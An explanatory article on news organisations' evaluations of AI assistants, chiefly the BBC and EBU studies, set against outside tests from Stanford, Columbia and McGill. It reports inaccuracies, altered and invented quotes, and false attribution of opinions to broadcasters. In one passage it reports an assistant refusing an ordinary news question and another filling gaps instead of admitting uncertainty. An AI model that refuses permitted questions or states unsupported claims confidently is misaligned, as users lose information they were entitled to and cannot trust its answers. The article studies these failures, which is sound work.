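# Affected institutions as evaluators of AI systems that reuse their work

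## What is an affected-party evaluation, and how does it differ from other tests of AI?

In December 2024 the BBC asked Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, how Gisèle Pelicot had found out that her husband was drugging her so that other men could rape her. Copilot answered that blackouts and memory loss had led her to discover the crimes, and cited a BBC article. A BBC journalist checked the answer against that article. According to the article, Pelicot learned of the crimes only when police showed her the videos they had found on her husband's devices.

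The BBC published this case in February 2025, with many others, in *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*. The study is an affected-party evaluation, in which an affected institution designs, runs or rates a test of an AI system. An affected institution is an organisation or profession whose work an AI system uses, and which gains or loses depending on how the system uses it. The term also applies outside news. When the British consumer association Which? tested AI tools, Copilot listed Which? as a source for a travel question but did not follow its advice.

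*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as empirical assessment that establishes what an AI system can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. An affected institution usually asks the narrower question of what happened to its own work when the system used it. Because it holds the originals, it can easily compare them with the system's output.

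### How many people get news from chatbots

The stakes grow as more people use AI assistants, which are consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini that answer questions, often by searching the web. A minority of people use them for news, though estimates of how many vary considerably with the wording of the survey question.

The widest survey is the Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). In a chapter of that report, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use ranged from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) describes a separate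 survey by the same institute, in which the share in six countries was 9%, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

National surveys with looser wording give higher numbers. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,166 American adults in August 2026 (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). It found that 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and that 65% never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The British regulator Ofcom gives a figure of 21% of adults in *News Report 2026* (2026), but it asks about the past month and invites people to count news they came across by chance.

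The surveys seem to disagree about the trend in the United States, but occasional use could well have grown while weekly use stayed the same. Tobitt (2026) notes in *Publishing trends for 2026* that the Digital News Report found no change in the United States or Britain. Most of the rise in Pew's survey came from people who answered "sometimes" (7% to 12%), while "often" rose only from 2% to 3%.

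Far more people encounter AI answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see such summaries at least sometimes. That figure covers searches on every subject, so it does not measure news use.

### Three ways AI systems reuse work

A developer first trains a language model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, including journalism, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The model keeps patterns from this text, and occasionally whole passages, but no record of where each fact came from. Its knowledge therefore goes out of date, it can blend two stories into one, and it cannot reliably credit a source. Permission is also in dispute. Cherwell (2026), Oxford's student newspaper, reported that the New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that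 they trained models on its journalism without authorisation.

Retrieval is the step in which an assistant fetches pages from the web or a database before it writes an answer. Most errors at this step come from choosing the wrong page. When asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied on a BBC live page from 2022 and described Nicola Sturgeon, who had since left office, as launching a new referendum campaign. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC and other public broadcasters, reports a worse case, in which Gemini was asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute and mistook a satirical Radio France segment for a factual report.

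Then the assistant summarises or quotes what it has found, and it can introduce errors even when the page is accurate. This happened in the Pelicot answer and in a Perplexity answer about the singer Liam Payne, which changed his family's description of him from a "kind, funny and brave soul" to a "kind, loving, and brave soul". Other answers presented one person's opinion as fact. ChatGPT and Copilot both described the proposed limits on assisted dying in Britain as strict and cited the BBC, but the word came from the MP who had put the bill forward.

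A tester can check for errors in retrieval and quotation by opening the cited page, but errors from training can't be traced this way. In December 2024, ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as part of the Hamas leadership, five months after his assassination. Either old training text or an old web page could have produced that error. Affected institutions therefore know much more about how assistants handle their pages than about what models learned from them in training. The broadcasters' method adds to this imbalance, because their prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own sources.

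### Who can evaluate

Five kinds of organization test AI systems. In the table, black-box access means that an evaluator can question a system and read its answers but can't see its internals, training data or usage logs.

| Evaluator | Stake | Expertise | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Sells the system | Knows the system; may lack knowledge of the subject | Internals, training data and logs |
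| A contractor the developer pays | Wants further contracts | Testing methods | Whatever the developer grants |
| An academic or public body | Funding, publications, a public mandate | Research methods; subject knowledge varies | Mostly black-box, sometimes more by agreement |
| A commercial rater | Sells ratings or data | Scoring many systems in the same way | Mostly black-box |
| An affected institution | Gains or loses by how the system uses its work | The subject, and its own originals | Black-box, plus its own archive |

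A developer evaluation is a test by the company that built the system. A third-party evaluation is a test by a body that neither built the system nor is directly affected by its use of the work, such as an academic group, a public body or a commercial rater. A contractor technically meets this definition even if the developer pays it to run the test.

An organisation can fit more than one category. Which? is a third party when it checks what a chatbot tells people about vaping, but an affected institution when the chatbot misuses Which?'s own travel advice. Academic bodies also have funders. The Google News Initiative, Google's programme for supporting journalism, has helped fund Reuters Institute research, according to the institute's own disclosure, which Cherwell reported.

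Taking part in a test also differs from controlling it. Adan and colleagues separate authority over the design (what to test, and how to score it) from control of the resources needed, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. In an international exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work and its main analysis. A newspaper whose reporters serve as raters in someone else's study similarly takes part without controlling it. A broadcaster that runs its own study controls the design, but it still depends on a product that the developer can change at any time. Among the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, those with authority over design but without control of resources were at most partially independent.

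They define independence as evaluators being able to use their own judgement and publish what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. The BBC meets that standard fairly well, since no AI company marked the answers or edited the report. But the definition leaves out the evaluator's own interests. The BBC can be free of Microsoft's influence and still have a conflict of interest, which is a stake in the outcome that could influence how an evaluator designs, rates or reports a test, even if it has no such effect in practice.

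### What affected institutions have at stake

Broadcasters say their reputation is at stake. The EBU cites BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, even though the source did not produce the summary.

Traffic also matters, since publishers earn from visits. The same report mentions a fall of 25% to 30% in the readers who reach the Financial Times through search, and suggests that AI answers may be diverting people. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of people say they always or often click through from AI to the original news source, against 19% from search. But those are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% in those markets use chatbots for news, so more than four in ten of those users say they always or often click through.

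Affected parties can also have a financial interest in how their work is used. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's announcement of the EBU study, included a call for creators to receive a fair share of the returns from their content. Publishers in court have legal claims to protect. Translators and other professionals may be rating a system that could take their jobs.

Not all of these interests favour a harsh verdict. A publisher with a licensing deal earns money when an assistant carries its work, so a damning result embarrasses its business partner, although it might also help the publisher demand better attribution at the next renewal. A publisher that is suing has more reason to document harm, but the evidence it needs depends on its claim. Accurate summaries help if it argues that chatbot answers replace its articles, but it needs garbled ones to argue that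 the chatbot damages its name. Many publishers have not decided whether to cooperate with AI companies. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the Digital News Report on the dilemma of whether to allow AI platforms access to publishers' content at all. The BBC ordinarily blocks the assistants it tested, yet it uses AI to write subtitles and offers to work with the companies. To know which result would serve a tester's interests, readers have to look at its contracts and lawsuits.

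### The five steps of an evaluation

Before testing starts, a tester needs a construct, the quality that the test is meant to measure. Two constructs that sound alike, such as factual accuracy and faithful attribution, can give opposite results. Copilot's answer about Scottish independence was faithful to the page it cited but wrong about the present, so it would pass a test of attribution and fail a test of accuracy. Its answer about shoplifting included details that seem to have come from a police website but credited them to BBC articles that did not contain them. Those details might pass the accuracy test but would fail the attribution test.

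From there every evaluation goes through the same five steps, and the tester has choices to make at each.

1. Choose the questions. The BBC took 100 from topics that people had searched for on Google, kept to events it had covered, and preferred questions that call for understanding over ones that ask for a single fact. This probably raised the error rate. In the later EBU study, raters found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A tester could get almost any result between those figures by changing the mix. The BBC's preference is defensible all the same, because wanting more depth or explanation is the commonest reason that people give the Reuters Institute for using chatbots for news.

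2. Generate the answers. The tester picks the product, the version, the date, the language and the exact wording. The BBC began each prompt with "Use BBC News sources where possible" and lifted its block on the assistants for the duration. This gave it plenty of its own material to check, under conditions that an ordinary user would not have met. It used paid versions of some assistants, whereas the EBU study used free ones. Users can also get different answers to the same question, so it matters how often the tester asks.

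3. Rate the answers. Somebody has to decide who marks, against which criteria, and where a slip becomes serious. For accuracy, the BBC drew the line at errors that "could materially mislead the reader", and two careful people can differ about that. Blinding means hiding from raters which system produced an answer, or who commissioned the test. The BBC removed the companies' names and shuffled the order of the answers, so its journalists did not know whether they were marking Gemini or ChatGPT. They did know that they were marking for the BBC, and many were checking answers that cited their own articles. In a small trial the raters agreed with one another moderately well, which suggests that a different panel would have moved some answers across the line.

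4. Analyse the ratings. Much depends here on what the analyst divides by. BBC raters found eight quotes that an assistant had altered, or that did not appear in the cited article. Set against the 62 answers that quoted the BBC, they give an error rate of 13%; set against all 362 answers in the study, about 2%. The foreword to the BBC's report turns the 13% into a share of "the quotes", though the analysis had counted answers. An answer can contain several quotes, so the true share of faulty quotes may be lower.

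5. Publish. The tester decides whether to publish at all, which number goes in the headline, how much of the raw material to release, and what to ask for in the same breath. The BBC printed a selection of full answers with its reviewers' comments, so a reader can check those judgements one by one. The EBU report used its findings to call for greater control by publishers over the use of their content, and for attention from regulators. The BBC also proposed regular evaluations, and thought that they "may sit best with a regulator or research institute".

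## How did public broadcasters test AI assistants, and what did they find?

Public broadcasters have run two large tests of AI assistants. The BBC ran the first alone in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much bigger one with 22 broadcasters, including the BBC, in May and June 2025 and published the results that October. In both tests, journalists marked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

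### The BBC study

The BBC put 100 questions about the news to the four assistants and rated 362 answers. Its journalists found at least one significant issue, such as an error that could mislead a reader, in 51% of the answers, and at least a minor issue in 91%.

Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that Gemini had significant issues in more than 60% of its answers and Perplexity in just above 40%, with Copilot and ChatGPT in between. For accuracy alone, Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues (46%), but Perplexity had the highest rate when minor issues were included (over 80%).

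Some of the errors could have affected what people did. Gemini wrote that the NHS advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, but the NHS recommends vaping as a way to quit. ChatGPT and Perplexity both wrote that a rise in the energy price cap applied across the United Kingdom, although the BBC articles they cited made clear that it did not apply in Northern Ireland. Copilot's figure for prisoners released early was wrong by a factor of three.

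The 51% includes answers that cited no BBC articles, so error rates for answers that used BBC journalism fit the BBC's complaint better. Among answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced a factual error, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. Digital Content Next (2025), a trade body for publishers, reports that 34% of Gemini's answers made errors in using BBC sources, as did 27% of Copilot's, 17% of Perplexity's and 15% of ChatGPT's.

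### How the EBU study worked

The BBC study covered one broadcaster in one language. The EBU's study included 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, to find out whether the same faults occurred elsewhere.

The project team started from a long list of questions that audiences had typed into search engines. It kept the 30 that the most participants had published something about, without considering the questions' difficulty or trying to trick the assistants. These core questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added their own questions about local stories, but nearly all the published percentages come from the core set.

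Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the four assistants the 30 core questions, starting a new chat every time. The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of answers and a maximum of 2,760 answers (23 × 30 × 4). Refusals, failed attempts and absent raters reduced the total to 2,709.

The team hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers on five criteria:

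- **Accuracy:** whether the facts were right, with a separate question about direct quotes.
- **Sourcing:** whether the sources that the assistant gave supported its claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether a reader could tell one from the other.
- **Editorialisation:** whether the assistant added a value judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.
- **Context:** whether a reader who was not an expert would have enough background to understand the answer.

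For each criterion, journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, so later developments in a story did not count against the assistant. Some journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check.

The overall count included every answer with a significant issue on at least one criterion. If an assistant failed each of five criteria 10% of the time, and the failures were independent, the count would include 41% of its answers. The overall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the figures for each criterion.

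The team left out the AI summaries that Google places above its search results because they often did not appear for news questions in trials.

### What the prompt prefix did

As in the BBC study, every prompt began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material. One prompt from NPR, the American public radio network, was "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The broadcasters also lifted their technical blocks on the assistants while they collected answers. As a result, 2,221 of the 2,709 answers (82%) referred to the broadcaster's content.

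Naming a broadcaster in the questions made the test less realistic, since somebody who wants to know who the pope is would probably not name one. It also made new kinds of error possible. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that according to 1tv.ge he had not. ChatGPT falsely claimed that the German broadcaster ZDF had no information on the World Cup. ZDF objected that such claims damage its reputation, but users who don't mention ZDF would be unlikely to receive them.

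The prefix probably affected Gemini most. In 54% of its answers, raters noted an incorrect or unverifiable claim about sources, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to the Spanish broadcaster. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to the prefix by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini credited several findings to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

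The broadcasters did not ask the same questions without the prefix, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's poor result came from it. Even a small comparison would have helped. The prefix is harder to blame for missing links, which users need however they phrase a question. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and the study automatically counted a missing link as a significant sourcing issue.

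The prefix could also have helped the assistants, because it directed them to professional journalism and the broadcasters had lifted the usual blocks on their sites. Given a plain question and with those blocks in place, an assistant might have relied on worse material. The bias could run in either direction and could differ between assistants.

### The results

Raters found a significant issue in 45% of the core answers, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The assistants failed to separate opinion from fact in 6% of answers, and they editorialised in 6% of the answers that referred to the broadcaster's content.

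The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had a significant issue. The EBU's 20% figure for accuracy combines two ratings, which the table shows separately. The quotes column covers only answers that contained a quote.

| Assistant | Answers rated | Any criterion | Sourcing | General accuracy | Direct quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
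| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Gemini raises the average a lot. Without it, the number of answers with a significant issue is about

0.37 × 675 + 0.36 × 678 + 0.30 × 681 ≈ 698,

and 698 out of 2,034 is 34%. Gemini supplied a quarter of the answers but about 42% of those with a significant issue. The effect on sourcing is even greater, where the rate falls from 31% to 18% once Gemini is out.

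Despite its low overall rank, Gemini had the fewest significant issues of the four assistants on general accuracy. It did worst on direct quotes, and when the EBU combined the two ratings, all four assistants fell between 18% and 22%. The overall ranking is therefore almost useless for judging which assistant was most likely to give a false answer, though anyone who wanted to check where an answer came from had good reason to avoid Gemini. Copilot's weakness was context, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to its short answers.

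The full title of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) adds "45% of the time", but that figure covers more than misrepresentation. It includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing link or too little background, and some of the answers did not use the broadcaster's work. A closer measure appears deep in the full report. Of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content, 15% got something in it significantly wrong. Adding answers that falsely attributed opinions to a broadcaster, or credited it without evidence, would raise this number, but the EBU does not publish a combined figure. Even 15% is a serious error rate for a news product, and it would have supported the broadcasters' case more reliably than 45%.

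The subject of the question also mattered, as the gap between the World Cup and trade war questions showed. Assistants struggled when facts were changing or in dispute. For example, 47% of answers about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue other than sourcing. The 22 broadcasters had to coordinate, so they set the questions further in advance than in the BBC study, and fewer concerned breaking news. The study may therefore understate how often assistants fail on questions about the day's news.

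### What the faults looked like

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him by the time the broadcasters asked their questions. On 28 May ChatGPT told Yle, in Swedish, that Francis still led the Catholic Church. Gemini and Copilot made the same mistake in Dutch, although Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the study's companion guide to errors, reports that a source ChatGPT cited contained the right name. In that case, the model gave the old answer even though retrieval had returned the correct information.

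Errors in quotes were subtler. The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity had Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, object to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the BBC article she had spoken of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity kept her meaning but changed much of her wording, which would not have misled a reader who wanted the gist of the dispute, but a reporter who copied the quote would have had to print a correction. Two other quotes in the answer, one credited to the union and one to the city council, appear to be invented.

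When SVT asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini replied that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" believed he had undermined democratic institutions. SVT had reported such criticism but had not made it. Gemini repeated this claim about SVT in its summary, beside a link to an American think tank. What it said about Hungary might well pass an accuracy check, but being listed among a politician's critics is a serious matter for a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality.

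Missing context could make a correct number misleading. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11%. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

Anyone can check the pope's name or compare two versions of a quote, but identifying a missing qualification or a misplaced opinion depends more on the rater's judgment. The share of answers rated as having a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters.

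### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC took part in both studies, so the EBU report compares its results from the two. In the BBC study, 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of 237 in the EBU study. The analysts added the BBC's own local questions to the core set to make the later sample larger.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of a difference measures how far it would typically vary between samples of this size. Here it is

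√(0.51 × 0.49 / 362 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 237) ≈ 0.041,

or 4.1 percentage points. A fall of 14 points is about 3.4 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if nothing had changed. This calculation treats every answer as independent, and they were not, since four assistants answered each question and a difficult one could trip up all of them. But even if that doubled the variance, the fall would still be 2.4 standard errors.

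The difference in results doesn't necessarily mean that the quality of the assistants changed, because the questions and products also differed. The 2025 questions were less tied to breaking news, which should have made that test easier. But in 2024 the BBC had used the enterprise version of ChatGPT and the "Pro" versions of Copilot and Perplexity, whereas in 2025 it used free versions of all the assistants, which should have made good answers less likely. These changes should have had opposite effects, and no one knows which effect was larger.

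Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3% of answers, and serious gaps in context fell from 22% to 13%. The number of answers without a direct link dropped from 25 to one. Accuracy problems fell much less, from 31% to 25%. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors and could well be chance. Most of it came from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT offers the cleanest comparison because it ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

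The assistants also refused less often, declining 13 of the BBC's questions in the earlier study and one in the later study. Across all the broadcasters in the EBU study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions. Some refusals were plainly failures, as when Copilot would not discuss the Frosta case, a major Norwegian news story about a doctor accused of abusing patients. But an assistant that answers almost everything will also answer when it lacks good information. A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation where a good journalist would have said what was not known.

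### What the broadcasters did with the results

The study's most practical product, its toolkit, describes a good answer under four headings (accuracy, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and sourcing) and sorts what can go wrong into 38 types, with examples from the broadcasters. Fourteen of the types concern sourcing. These distinctions help engineers because different faults need different repairs. A fabricated fact, an unfaithful summary and an outdated page can all produce a false sentence, but better search will fix only the last. The EBU offers the toolkit to AI companies, newsrooms, researchers and the public, and says it is not exhaustive.

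The EBU also asked AI companies to publish their own results regularly, by language and market, and pressed European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism. Then came a campaign. InPublishing's *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* describes how the EBU joined two publishers' associations, WAN-IFRA and FIPP, to demand that AI systems stop distorting news. Supporters endorse five principles:

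1. AI tools should use news content only with the originator's consent.
2. Those who use news content should recognise its value.
3. Users should be able to see and verify the original source.
4. AI systems should reflect the diversity of the news media.
5. Technology companies should work openly with media organisations on shared standards.

The study is directly relevant to the principle about sources. It provides no evidence about consent, because the broadcasters had opened their sites for the test, or about the value of news content. The demands about consent and value may be reasonable, but they need to be supported by other arguments.

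The clearest change by a technology company came before either study was published, and a single error prompted it. In December 2024 an AI-generated notification from Apple falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of an American insurance executive, had shot himself, and made it appear that BBC News had reported this. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended its AI-generated news notifications in January 2025 (Owen, 2025). The error was easy to prove and appeared under the BBC's name on users' phones. Statistics about thousands of chatbot answers instead put pressure on four companies at once, and each can say its product has since changed. When the Facts In: Facts Out campaign began, Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, still complained that the AI industry was not making accuracy a priority.

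The products changed quickly. The EBU study tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash. By 16 October 2025, a few days before publication, free users of ChatGPT had a version of GPT-5, while Gemini's default was still 2.5 Flash. The results describe the free assistants of mid-2025, so they can't be treated as current error rates.

The numbers have nonetheless stayed in use. In July 2026, at an event alongside the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the EBU called for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news. It also asked governments to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in their national AI rules. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) repeats the 45% figure, which by then was based on answers more than a year old. The EBU said in October 2025 that it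 was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round seems to have appeared. The work involved is a likely reason. The EBU acknowledges in its report that the method relies heavily on journalists' time and needs more development before anyone can repeat it regularly at scale.

NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, has since run a different test with a more favourable result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although NPR advised more caution about the AI summaries in some search engines. An assistant can reject propaganda and still misquote a union leader or leave out its sources, so this result doesn't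 show that the faults found in 2025 have gone away.

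## Do outside researchers who test AI on news reach the same results?

In February 2026, a Stanford-led team tested six chatbots on the day's headlines, and the best ones answered about 95% of the questions correctly. Four months earlier, the broadcasters had reported significant issues in 45% of AI answers about the news. Teams at Columbia University and McGill University studied whether chatbots credit the journalism they use, and their results look much more like the broadcasters'.

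### How accurate the answers were

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, in *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, built their test from articles the BBC had published that day. Every day for two weeks, they used 25 questions from each of six BBC services, in English (for the United States and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. That made 2,100 questions and, with six chatbots, 12,600 answers. Each question asked for a detail, such as a figure, a time or a name, and offered five options. One asked what stage the actor James Van Der Beek's bowel cancer had reached when doctors first detected it. The chatbots could search the web, and they got credit for the right option whatever source they used.

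Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that the researchers included for reference, was right 69.0% of the time.

Multiple choice makes a test easier. When the researchers switched off web search for the American and Canadian questions, the chatbots still chose correctly 51% to 61% of the time, although guessing among the five options would have given 20%. The researchers also asked one day's questions both with and without options. Without them, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, while the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. People who use chatbots don't get a list of options, so the lower figure is closer to what they experience.

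The format also sometimes lowered a chatbot's score. GPT-5 explained correctly that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, but answered with the letter for a different ministry. Because the BBC's article always determined the right answer, a chatbot also lost marks if other evidence led it to a different number. The BBC had reported that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok calculated an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose five million, which was marked wrong.

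Accuracy averaged between 89% and 91% for five of the BBC services but only 79% for Hindi, where every chatbot did worst. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but had trouble finding the right page. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but GPT-5 found an English-language industry website and answered 10%. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The test's design probably explains part of the gap. BBC Hindi carries more local news, which chatbots handle badly in every language, and the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have tilted the search results towards English. The EBU study covered 14 languages but not Hindi, so the broadcasters could not have found this gap.

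Retrieval caused most of the errors in other languages as well. Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. They attributed 39% to a failure to find relevant material and 33% to reliance on a related page that gave different details. All three chose the same category for only about half of the answers, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also report that a chatbot that found the right page nearly always took the right answer from it. The broadcasters found many distorted summaries of accurate pages, but they and the researchers may both be right, because a multiple-choice question about one fact can hardly detect an altered quote or a missing qualification.

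The chatbots did far worse when a question contained a mistake. Over four days, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 American and Canadian questions and added a sixth option for rejecting the question. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions fell to 70% (Grok 4), 55% (Gemini 3 Pro), 46% (Claude) and 19% (GPT-5). After the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson died, the researchers wrote in one altered question that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died at 84, and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 gave the son's real birth name and did not mention that he was alive. Everything in its answer was true, but it would have left a user believing that the son had died.

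This weakness matters because people do mix up names and dates. But the researchers designed the mistakes to be hard to spot, and they used few questions, all in English. The 19% shows how GPT-5 handled questions containing these mistakes, not how accurate it is for ordinary users.

### Whether the answers credited the source

The earliest outside test measured only sourcing. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported an experiment by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia's journalism school. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

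The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They rarely expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed uncertainty only 15 times. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links.

Few people ask a chatbot to identify the source of an excerpt, as the researchers acknowledge, but an assistant that can't match a passage to its publisher is unlikely to credit publishers reliably. The sample also included publishers with licensing deals, which helps test whether failures came from a lack of permission. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper allowed OpenAI's search crawler and its owner had a partnership with OpenAI.

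Bridgman and Owen (2026), of McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, used more natural questions in *AI News Audit*. They collected 2,267 prominent Canadian news stories in English and French from January 2024 to February 2026, then asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about each one with web search switched off. For stories from before a model's training ended, 74% of the answers showed at least partial knowledge, and 92% of those answers gave no source.

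The 92% is weaker evidence of bad conduct than it sounds, because a model answering from memory could only guess at its source, and the researchers had told the models to be concise. The 74% is also uncertain, because a made-up answer could be counted as knowledge. The cheaper ChatGPT model's answers seemed to show some knowledge of 89% of the stories from before its training ended, but also of 72% of the later ones, which it could not have seen. A burst water main caused Calgary's water crisis in June 2024, but the model invented a flash flood when asked about it. The sharp drop in accuracy for stories after each model's cutoff date is better evidence that the models had learned from news reports, though those reports could have come from wire services or Wikipedia as well as from Canadian newsrooms.

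Bridgman and Owen's other test is more informative about credit, because the models could search the web. They asked about the subjects of 140 recent articles from seven outlets. When the question didn't name an outlet or ask for sources, 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. About two-thirds covered some of the article's distinctive reporting, which the researchers treat as enough to reduce a reader's need to visit the site. That threshold is low, since most of those answers covered the article only in part and fewer than 2% of all answers reproduced it word for word. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the share of answers that named it rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude). The companies could therefore make their models credit outlets much more often than they do by default.

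The Stanford team also counted how many answers cited the BBC, whose articles had supplied every question. According to the team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of answers, the two Gemini models in 7% and 4%, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. A low figure may reflect well on a company, because the BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over unauthorised copying. But Claude still got 90% of the answers right by using other websites that carried the same facts. The broadcasters lifted their blocks for their own studies, so they could not observe AI systems working around a block in this way. This is probably the more common way for a newsroom's work to reach a user without credit.

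### How neutral the testers are

None of the three teams is an affected institution, but each has ties to one side or the other.

The Tow Center is part of a school that trains journalists, and Columbia Journalism Review asks for support as a "media defender". These ties could have influenced the choice of task, since testing attribution serves publishers' interests. They were less likely to influence the marking, because anybody can check whether a link works or a headline is right.

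Bridgman and Owen are academics with a firm position on policy: they write that AI companies extract value from journalism, and they think regulation may have to go beyond attribution. The Canadian government's culture department partly funds their observatory. They did not register their analysis in advance, and they adjusted the threshold for reproduction while they worked on the data. They also used AI at every stage, including Claude, one of the products they were testing. An OpenAI model graded many of the answers, and an Alibaba model graded them again. Agreement between the two models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on how an answer cited its sources but only about 0.5 on accuracy. The audit's findings on attribution therefore deserve more trust than its findings on errors.

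The Stanford study has closer ties to the AI industry. The paper lists two of its eight authors, Federico Bianchi and James Zou, at Together AI, a company that hosts AI models for customers, though Zou is also at Stanford. Another author, Suzgun, holds a fellowship from Google, whose Gemini 3 Flash ranked first and also wrote the questions. The team estimates that using Gemini to write the questions could have shifted the top scores by about one percentage point, which is more than Gemini's lead over Grok. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, but an effect of that size could not explain scores above 90%. The team also reported a weakness in another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, which accepted a fifth of the false premises.

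### Why "over 90% correct" and "45% with a significant issue" can both be true

The tests differ in almost every part of their design.

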